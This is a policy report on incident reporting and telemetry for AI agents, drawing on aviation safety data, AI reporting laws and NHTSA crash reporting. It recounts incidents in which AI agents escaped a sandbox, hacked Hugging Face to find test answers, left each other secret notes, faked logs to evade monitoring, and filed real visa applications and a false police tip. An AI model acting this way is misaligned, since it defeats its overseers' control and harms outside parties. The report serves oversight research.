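ASIAS has contributed to several documented changes. In 2009, its analysis of terrain warnings, which alert crews that they are flying too close to the ground, led a joint industry-government team to adopt three safety measures. At Denver, aircraft approaching two parallel runways were setting off each other's collision warnings. ASIAS data helped persuade the FAA and the industry to angle one approach away from the other in 2022, after about a decade of work on the problem.

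It is harder to say how much safer ASIAS has made flying. In the autumn of 2007, just as ASIAS was starting, the same joint team announced that the rate of fatal airline accidents had fallen by 83%, so ASIAS cannot have caused that fall. Most accounts of its later successes come from the programme itself.

Confidentiality also limits what the regulator can do with the results. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the FAA acknowledged being partly constrained by the confidentiality agreements. An FAA official defended them as necessary to get the data at all, and credited the system with helping to bring about 16 major safety initiatives.

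### Thousands of close encounters near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport. The helicopter was flying a published route beside the Potomac River. A helicopter over the riverbank at 200 feet, the route's maximum height, would pass only about 75 feet below a jet approaching one of the runways.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate aviation, soon found that existing data had shown the danger. KBIA (2025) reported that the airport had 944,179 commercial flight operations between October 2021 and December 2024. In the same period, airplanes and helicopters came close to each other 15,214 times, or about once for every 62 operations. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

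The problem looked more common in some sources than in others. Most of these figures come from the NTSB's analysis, which its chair presented to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). The last figure comes from BTPM (2025).

| Source | What it counted | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| FAA risk-detection software | Airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet | 390 |
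| Ground receivers | Cockpit orders to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | 15 |
| Radar records | Helicopter on either of two routes within 500 feet of an airplane | 5.6 |
| Pilots' reports to airline programmes | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | About 1.5 |
| FAA database of near-collision reports | Near-collisions of any kind since 1987 | Less than 0.1 |

The rows cover different years and kinds of event, so the gap between 390 and 1.5 does not mean that pilots failed to report nearly all events. The 85 closest encounters average 2.2 a month, not far above the rate of pilots' reports. The pilots' reports also described problems that distances alone could not show, such as trouble with radio calls and the strain on controllers handling airplanes and helicopters at once.

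The absence of earlier collisions was weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, a record of 944,179 operations without a collision rules out only collision rates above about 3.2 per million operations. At that airport's traffic level, a rate that high would mean nearly one collision a year. A longer record would narrow the range, but only if the traffic had stayed much the same.

### Why nobody acted on the data

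Some of the organisations that could have reduced the risk did not have the data. The airline, PSA, took part in ASIAS but could not see the distance measurements. The Army did not take part, had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data, and received almost no reports from its pilots. ASIAS had access to the distance measurements and the collision-avoidance orders, but its analysts did not actively monitor either.

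The FAA had more data than anyone else. Its software generated 874 reports of possible risk around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near-collision, even though pilots and controllers were reporting close calls at the time. Homendy attributes this to subjective reviews that focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, though two aircraft can come dangerously close even when the pilot and controller follow every rule.

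"Too close" also had no standard definition, which made it hard to compare airports or follow one airport over time. Someone who saw 390 a month in 2024 might not have known whether that was unusual. Similarly, a precise count of agents' near misses would not help much unless the vendor had decided in advance how many would lead it to investigate.

Too many alerts can also make people less responsive. Homendy cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of the alarms warning controllers of a possible collision were a nuisance. Security teams monitoring agents would face the same problem if they received every alarm from a detector like the one in the earlier example.

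Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had been in close encounters. A helicopter without the right equipment can set off a warning in an airliner's cockpit while its own pilot notices nothing. One operator changed its procedures when it learned that this was happening. Similarly, the company that could prevent an AI agent's mistake may not know about it. For example, a cloud host will not add a delay before deletion if nobody tells it that agents keep deleting the wrong things.

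Some controllers understood the danger and, after a helicopter and a jet nearly collided in 2013, proposed moving or removing that part of the route. They repeated the proposal in later years. They also asked the FAA to mark the risky areas on helicopter charts, but it refused because its chart specifications reserved "hotspot" markings for ground movements. Better data might have strengthened the controllers' case, but the FAA already had their warnings and did not act on them.

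The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the placement of the helicopter route and the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations among the probable causes, and the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor. The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters, and promptly notify everyone involved in one. It also recommended that the Army start monitoring its helicopters' flight data.

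The NTSB's recommendations are not binding. By September 2026, it had rated the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). An independent body can analyse data honestly and publish its findings, but it usually has to rely on others to act on them.

### Design choices from nine industries

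Several researchers have proposed aviation as a model for AI. The most systematic comparison is Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They chose nine US industries with well-established reporting, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare. From earlier research, they drew up seven questions that the designer of any reporting system has to answer:

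- Is the goal to learn from incidents or to hold companies responsible for them?
- Who sends reports, and who receives them?
- Do the reports concern safety, security or people's rights?
- Do they cover only harm, or also near misses and hazards?
- Is reporting voluntary or mandatory?
- Who knows the reporter's identity?
- What happens after someone reports?

They then classified existing systems by their answers and looked for common practices. This method gives good evidence of which choices tend to go together but weaker evidence of which ones improve safety, because Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries whose reporting systems were already robust.

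Their most useful conclusion is that one reporting system can rarely serve both learning and punishment. Fear of a fine discourages the candid reports that people learn from, so a government that wants both may need two systems. Mandatory reports usually cover serious harm and go to a regulator. Voluntary reports often go to an organisation that cannot punish anyone, and they can cover near misses, which by one estimate from healthcare are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

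Copying ASRS does not guarantee that companies will take part. Wei and Heim report that the US rail regulator set up a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. NASA's independence was evidently not enough to persuade most companies that reporting was worth the trouble.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and already hold back technical information about their models. The same model can cause harm in many different industries, so more kinds of organisation would have to report. Some aviation programmes also rely on labour unions as partners, and the AI industry has almost none.

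### Which parts could work for AI agents

Several aviation reporting practices could work for AI even if agents don't resemble aircraft. An independent recipient could collect reports, although choosing a pooled body that vendors and deployers would all trust is a separate problem. As in ASIAS, contributors could keep their own data and receive a benchmark in return for taking part. A company could also promise not to punish employees who promptly report an agent's mistake, and give them a receipt like NASA's strip.

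Other parts of the aviation model depend on a stability that AI agents lack. Airlines fly a fairly small number of aircraft types, and each stays in service for decades. The work on Denver's approaches could take ten years because the runways and most of the aircraft types were still in use when it ended. A vendor may replace an agent's model several times a year, and deployers change its tools and permissions in between. The vendor might therefore replace a new version before deployers had run enough sessions to show whether its incident rate was double that of the previous version.

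Flight recorders also measure physical quantities. Software can calculate the distance between two aircraft without knowing what either pilot intended, yet the FAA still lacked an agreed definition of a close encounter. AI agents have no standard recorder, and whether a deletion was an incident often depends on what the user wanted. An AI scheme would do best to start with events that software can detect, such as an agent writing to a folder outside its task, and leave the rest to human reports.

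A promise not to punish is valuable to a pilot because the FAA can take away the licence she needs for her job. A developer whose agent deletes a shared folder has no such licence and is more likely to worry about an employer or a customer, and a regulator's waiver would not bind either of them. Companies would want their own protection, which depends on what AI law requires them to disclose. If no regulator can impose serious penalties, an offer to waive them would give companies little reason to take part.

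Nobody can hide the crash of an airliner, and this is the hardest condition to reproduce for AI agents. The collision near Washington led the NTSB to obtain and compare records from the FAA, the Army and the airline, and it discovered that there had been warnings for years. When an agent destroys a company's data, the company can restore a backup and tell no one, and then no investigator will look for earlier near misses.

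## What must companies report to regulators now, and would telemetry fit the law?

The AI reporting laws in force in December 2026 require a report only after a severe event, and they apply mainly to companies that build the most powerful models. They don't require companies to report incident rates or most near misses. Companies could submit telemetry under some provisions, but a company that did so voluntarily might have less legal protection than one that filed a mandatory report.

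### Who has to report what

The EU's AI Act has reporting rules for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to "frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model.

| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
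|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | A "serious incident" | A "critical safety incident" | Nearly the same as California's |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
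| If someone may soon die or be badly hurt | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same as California's |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the state or EU publishes | No routine publication | Anonymised totals every year from 2027 | Anonymised totals from 2028 |
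| What stays confidential | Reports, including trade secrets | Individual reports and risk summaries | Individual reports and risk summaries |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In the EU, an incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for model providers, signatories have 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

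The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but most coding agents would not count as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days, but within 10 days for a death and 2 for a disruption of critical infrastructure. These reports are also confidential. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in most cases until as late as December 2027. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* does not list them among the parts of the Act that took effect in August 2026.

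California sets a very high threshold. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

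- harm from such a catastrophe
- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

New York's final law uses almost the same definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and has a 72-hour deadline.

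Congress could still override all three state laws. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June draft that would suspend state laws on AI development. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. But according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), US reporting duties still came largely from the states at the end of November.

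### How the Hugging Face hack became public

The first major test of these rules came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes what happened next:

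1. The models were in an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages.
2. They found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.
3. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test.
4. They broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials.

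Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was responsible. On July 16, it announced that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test and said so publicly several days later. The public first heard about the hack from the victim, and reporting laws played no part.

OpenAI later let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left each other secret notes, and 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had handled the incident. The investigators learned a lot about the agents,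 but not whether OpenAI could have stopped them earlier.

### Why California said no report was due

At a hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

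The clause on deception comes closest to fitting. The outside investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, apparently to get around monitoring. The law's exclusion for testing applies only to this clause, and only to tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill, so it does not appear to qualify, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. It is harder to say whether the faked logs showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

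Before SB 53 passed, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for "large" developers from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have since called for a stronger SB 53.

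### Did OpenAI have to tell the EU?

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face hack, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta argue that the hack might not meet the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused no death, injury, infrastructure failure or serious damage to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this hack was reportable but that future ones may not be.

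Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies formal questions. The questions to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Fischer and Presta call this an investigation.

OpenAI has handled other incidents differently. In September, the Commission confirmed that the company had filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that a wiki full of agents' messages is even harder to fit into the definition, and that the Commission did not say when the report arrived or which article it came under. But in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident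 de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". If a company can report the takeover of an abandoned wiki but not a software security incident, the number of reports the AI Office receives will be a poor measure of how many incidents there were.

### Twenty visa applications

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). When that form failed to load, the model found the real one online and submitted it instead, in May and again in August. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode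 to the government.

The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. In mid-October, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing how AI companies would report to federal officials. That design would determine what the government publishes or keeps confidential. The demand also has no clear basis in statute. In September, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that there was no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had caused no concrete harm. Fischer and Presta described the same gap in late November.

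Older federal and state laws cover some cases. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. If an agent deleted a private company's source code, neither rule would usually apply.

On October 16, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that comes much closer to what safety telemetry would need. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, as NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* lists it, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The visa applications seem to fit this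 definition.

The guidance also defines near misses and sets up channels for reporting them, but as its title indicates, it concerns training and evaluation. If a customer's coding agent deleted a shared folder, the event could meet the definition but fall outside the guidance's scope. The definition also excludes actions caused mainly by an attacker, such as someone who hides instructions in a web page, so a telemetry scheme would have to count those separately.

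### What the thresholds leave out

Neither the PocketOS deletion nor the 12 deleted folders in the earlier example would have met California's threshold, even if all 12 deletions had happened at one company. These laws reasonably focus on catastrophes, but that means regulators won't see the smaller failures that might precede one.

SB 53 also puts the duty to report on frontier developers, although PocketOS, the deployer, had most of the evidence. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California too, but the same definition applies. A developer's deadline starts only when it discovers the incident, so a developer that keeps no customer data might never have to report one.

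According to Hoefer, another of Anthropic's October disclosures was that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. If California's 15-day deadline had applied, Anthropic could have met it, because most of the delay came before anyone noticed. Automatic telemetry could shorten that part of the delay, which reporting deadlines don't address.

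No US state or EU rule described above requires developers to report the total number of sessions or actions in which their incidents occurred, so regulators could not calculate an incident rate even if every company reported perfectly. California's first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may contain little, since no known breakout has clearly met the threshold. It will also be difficult to keep companies anonymous if only a handful can appear in the totals.

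### Where telemetry could fit

The AI Act's rule on post-market monitoring for high-risk systems is the closest legal match for telemetry. It requires providers to collect and analyse data, including data from deployers, on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. A provider could meet part of this duty with monthly incident counts and capability inventories. Once the rule applies, it would cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not most coding agents.

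For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice is more promising. Hennis notes that near misses appear nowhere in the AI Act but three times in the Code. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify systemic risks, and may have to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model after one. The Code's measure on post-market monitoring also suggests methods such as watching public forums and software repositories. Deployers' telemetry would be a natural addition, and would probably show ordinary failures better than public forums do.

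The AI Office can also request information from companies directly. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, and the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said its requests covered how companies monitor the use of their models. A request for near-miss counts and the number of sessions those counts were drawn from would fit that subject.

Large developers in California must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. New York will require similar summaries from January. OpenAI has already studied its own employees' coding-agent sessions, so it could include misbehaviour rates in its summaries without collecting anything from customers. The main limitation is that the summaries cover a developer's own staff, who may use agents quite differently from staff at a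 hospital or a bank.

New York has the most flexible law. Its new office can add reporting requirements by rule "to facilitate safety and transparency", according to Wiley's alert. The office might use that power to require near-miss counts, though a company could challenge a rule that went far beyond catastrophic risk. The office opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The software for receiving regular submissions may therefore already be partly in place. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

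### Personal data and trade secrets

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to information about people, not companies. A monthly record reporting 300 sessions and no incidents would rarely be personal data, except perhaps for a one-person business. The record is more likely to be personal data if it includes a code for each developer or session. Replacing names with codes, called pseudonymisation, doesn't automatically take data outside the law.

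In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymous data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable way to identify anyone, but remain personal data for an organisation that can. A deployer that keeps the list linking codes to developers must therefore follow the GDPR when it sends the data, and must tell those developers who the recipients will be. A vendor without the list may have fewer duties. Telemetry can avoid most of this difficulty by leaving out individual codes, which aren't needed to calculate an incident rate.

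The counts are harder to produce lawfully than to send, because software has to read logs that contain personal data to produce them. If the software runs on a developer's laptop, a separate EU rule on accessing people's devices may also require consent unless the access is strictly necessary. Employers face further limits on monitoring staff. France's data protection authority fined an Amazon warehouse company €32 million over employee monitoring, though a court later reduced the fine.

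A company can lose trade secret protection if it doesn't take reasonable measures to keep the information secret. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but this doesn't protect a deployer whose secrets are in the vendor's telemetry. The deployer would need a contract that limits what the vendor may collect, how long it may keep the data and who else may see them. Coarse categories such as "database tool, can write" would also help, since they are unlikely to reveal trade secrets.

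### The "telemetry paradox"

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US think tank often sceptical of regulation, argues that legal uncertainty makes companies monitor their agents too little. In comments to NIST, it describes a "telemetry paradox" in which the detailed monitoring that makes agents secure also creates more sensitive data for privacy law to regulate.

One of its examples is a hospital whose agent processes insurance claims. The hospital needs records of the agent's tool calls and reasoning to detect attacks and billing errors, but those records may contain patients' health information. Another is a software company whose agent works in many customers' systems. The company needs to compare sessions to notice an intruder, but each customer's contract may set a different deadline for deleting the same log.

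The US Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, and ordered the delivery company Drizly to delete data it no longer needed. ICLE argues that a company can therefore face enforcement both for monitoring too little and for keeping too much data. It expects small deployers to suffer most, because large ones can afford more lawyers.

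The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day logs supports part of this argument, because many customers objected to the compliance work. But Anthropic and OpenAI then found ways to monitor data in customers' own accounts, so at least some of the conflict came from how the logging was designed, not from the law.

ICLE's evidence is also indirect. It consists of economic models of security spending and research on the GDPR's effects elsewhere, such as a study that linked the law to about a third of apps disappearing from Google's app store. Neither shows how many deployers have reduced their agent logging because of legal uncertainty. Some may log little because nobody has asked them to, or because they don't expect an incident.

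The argument applies much less to counts than to transcripts. Under ICLE's criteria, a restriction is avoidable friction if the data it covers are mainly for detecting breaches, are less intrusive than content, have strict limits on access and storage, and consist of unspecific signals such as tool-call metadata. Incident counts could meet all four conditions. ICLE wants NIST to classify telemetry by sensitivity, which would be useful even to someone who thinks existing privacy law is about right. It also accepts that some restrictions protect people, for example by preventing employers from reusing security data to judge their staff.

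### Public records and lawsuits

The public can normally request documents that a government agency holds. California exempts critical safety incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk and whistleblowers' reports from these requests, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. Monthly near-miss counts are not on that list, so a company that volunteered them would have to rely on a more general exemption, such as one for trade secrets, to keep them confidential. Bot Mutiny says New York's incident reports are also exempt, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says the exemption still applies when the office passes a report to another agency.

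These exemptions don't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy. Hoefer warns that a candid report, which explains what failed and when engineers knew, could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Telemetry creates a similar risk. If a vendor received 12 reports of the same fault in October and fixed it in January, a plaintiff could use those dates as evidence of negligence.

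Splitting each answer between two servers would help deployers, because the vendor would have no list of affected organisations to give a court. The vendor would still have the total, which is probably right, since a vendor that knows about a fault should have a reason to fix it.

Companies that contribute to US aviation safety programmes have legal protection against disclosure and some penalties, but no equivalent covers AI telemetry in general. The Code of Practice offers a much weaker assurance that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but it may not cover reports of an agent accidentally deleting a folder. The June draft bill would extend the Act through fiscal 2035.

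IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour, a rule that would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. The rule should cover only the report, because if it also covered the incident, a vendor could escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it.

### What GovAI would change

GovAI, an AI governance think tank, used the Hugging Face hack to argue for broader reporting laws in September. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations:

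| Recommendation | What it might have changed in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI might have had to report the irregular activity it detected in May |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The fact that the agents were in a test could not have been a reason to exclude the hack |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI could not have kept its own response out of the investigation |
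| Make it easier to trace agents to their operators | Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agents they were |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators might have been able to examine more than 18 days |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI would have had less reason to wait |
| Require plans to fix failures, and share the lessons | Other developers could have checked their own test environments |

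Independent investigation would probably add the most, because the biggest gap in the public account is what OpenAI knew before the attack. Better tracing would also help deployers. Hugging Face had to defend itself without knowing that another company could have switched the agents off.

GovAI's recommendations cover how developers report and investigate events, but not how often failures happen in ordinary use. Telemetry could measure that, especially for near misses. The coding agent in the earlier example had 360 near misses a month, so a regulator that required a written report on each would get 4,320 accounts of blocked commands a year from a single product. It would do better to ask for monthly counts of near misses, with the number of sessions, and require individual reports only for those that could have caused serious harm.

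## Could shared telemetry support oversight of the whole industry?

Shared telemetry could help regulators measure known faults and check whether fixes worked. It would need outside checks on the companies that send it, and it would be of little use in investigating a single serious incident. Two US agencies already run comparable systems, one for crashes of automated vehicles and one for the side effects of medicines.

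### What pooling would add

The earlier example concerned one vendor's agent, but some faults are in something that many agents share, such as a database server. Suppose a flaw in that server causes three unwanted deletions a month among each of five vendors' customers. An alarm set at 8 a month, like the one described earlier, would almost never go off at any one vendor, but it would nearly always go off if the vendors pooled their counts, for a total of 15.

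Pooling could also shorten the time it takes to detect a problem after a model update. Detecting a doubled incident rate takes 6 million sessions with the new version, which a vendor with 3 million sessions a month would need two months to collect. If four agent products of that size switched to the same new model together, they would collect that many in two weeks. Analysts would have to compare each product with its own past, and they might still confuse a fault in the model with a change that several vendors made around the same time.

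Regulators could benefit most from data on near misses, because current laws require little reporting before serious harm occurs. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, recounts how OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had used several public websites as message boards, including a dormant German wiki. Reuters had reported the story first, adding that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment". Monthly counts of unauthorised writes to outside websites might have prompted questions sooner, but only if someone had thought to track them.

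### Who proposes it

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) make the fullest proposal in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. They want governments to link three kinds of information: how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. The three kinds are usually held by different companies. Governments could start by asking for total use, use by industry and region, the purpose of requests, and how far applications let a model use tools. As a precedent, Stein et al. cite the UK's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies.

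Linking incident reports to usage data matters because a count of incidents doesn't show who else is exposed. If one model ran most of the agents in hospitals, for example, a single fault could affect many hospitals, and a regulator would need usage data to see that risk. Stein and colleagues, who argue for a policy but do not test it, admit that usage data could reveal market gaps to competitors and that voluntary schemes would over-represent companies on good terms with the government.

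*OpenAI's Telemetry*, from the newsletter Asimov Addendum, argues that regulators should use the metrics companies already track in their live products instead of inventing new ones. A company could give regulators restricted access to some of these metrics to meet its monitoring commitments under the EU's Code of Practice. This would be cheap, and a company has good reason to keep the metrics it uses accurate. But many of them measure speed, cost and how long people keep using the product. A company may have no metric for files an agent deletes outside its task, and it might change how it calculates a metric once a regulator starts relying on it.

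Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) proposes a system for reporting failures and harms. This would mostly produce accounts of events rather than routine counts. The brief argues that testing before release cannot reveal all the serious risks, and that governments could start small without a new agency or massive spending. It also argues that better evidence would let policymakers add rules only where there are real gaps, which should appeal to sceptics of regulation.

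### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Its order covers fully automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes within five days. The deadline applies if driving automation was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash and someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was struck, or an air bag went off. A crash involving an automated driving system also counts if a vehicle had to be towed away, and many minor crashes involving these systems go into monthly reports. The five days start when the company hears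 of the crash, even if its only source is a lawsuit or news story it has not verified. A similar rule for AI agents would stop a vendor from delaying its report until it was certain that its product had caused a loss.

A company may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla redacts all three in nearly all its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their written accounts. NHTSA still receives the full text, so the redactions mainly hinder researchers and the public.

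Redactions don't reliably hide which crash a report describes. Lambert has been matching Tesla's redacted reports to named fatal crashes in the local press by comparing the city, month, vehicle and time of day. Somebody could identify an AI deployer the same way from an incident record that gave the deployer's industry and region and the hour of an outage.

The order's biggest gap is that companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Tesla has filed about 85% of the driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, but nobody can calculate from the reports whether its systems crash more often per mile than other companies' systems. Lambert thinks Tesla's customers drive more miles with such systems than anyone else's. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns that a company with better telemetry may report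 more crashes simply because it knows about more. Some cars automatically send crash data to their maker, while other makers learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. It extended the one-day deadline for the most serious crashes to five days, dropped Level 2 crashes whose only qualifying feature was a tow-away, and stopped asking several companies to report the same crash. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency often took several days to follow up anyway, and that companies usually contacted it directly about the worst crashes. NHTSA estimates that reporting now takes the whole industry 19,208 hours a year, or roughly ten full-time jobs, down from 31,319 hours.

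Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the 2025 changes for removing some reports and doing little about underreporting. In 2026, NHTSA sought to extend the collection by three years. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported the extension but objected that companies could still redact the written accounts.

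NHTSA also stopped requiring a monthly report from companies that had nothing new to report. This saves staff time when people fill in the forms, but an AI scheme should not copy this change. Software can send a report of zero incidents with almost no effort, and without that report the recipient can't distinguish a month with no incidents from a broken connection.

### What the crash reports led to

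The case of Avride, a robotaxi company, shows how reports can lead to action. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that the agency opened an investigation on May 6 because of 16 reported crashes in a fleet of about 200 vehicles. Agency staff had watched video of each crash and seen cars change lanes into other vehicles and hit stationary objects. In June, NHTSA asked Avride for more information. Avride then reviewed the crashes together with its records of near misses and disengagements of the automated system. It decided on August 13 that it had to file a recall.

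NHTSA needed more than crash counts to get this far. It used video to see a pattern, and the near-miss records that helped confirm the problem had stayed with the company. The investigation also came too late to prompt the main fix, since software updates that Avride finished installing on April 27 had already corrected the fault, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026). The number of events also varies by document, as Avride's report refers to 21 incidents, not 16.

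In another case, Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo reported no collisions, so a crash-reporting order would not have captured these events. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing a fix, on November 17, 2025. That doesn't necessarily mean the fix failed. NHTSA opened its query almost a year later, so the period after the fix may be longer, with more cars on the road. A rate per mile, or per school bus encountered, would be a much better test of the fix than a count.

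### Sending the question to the data

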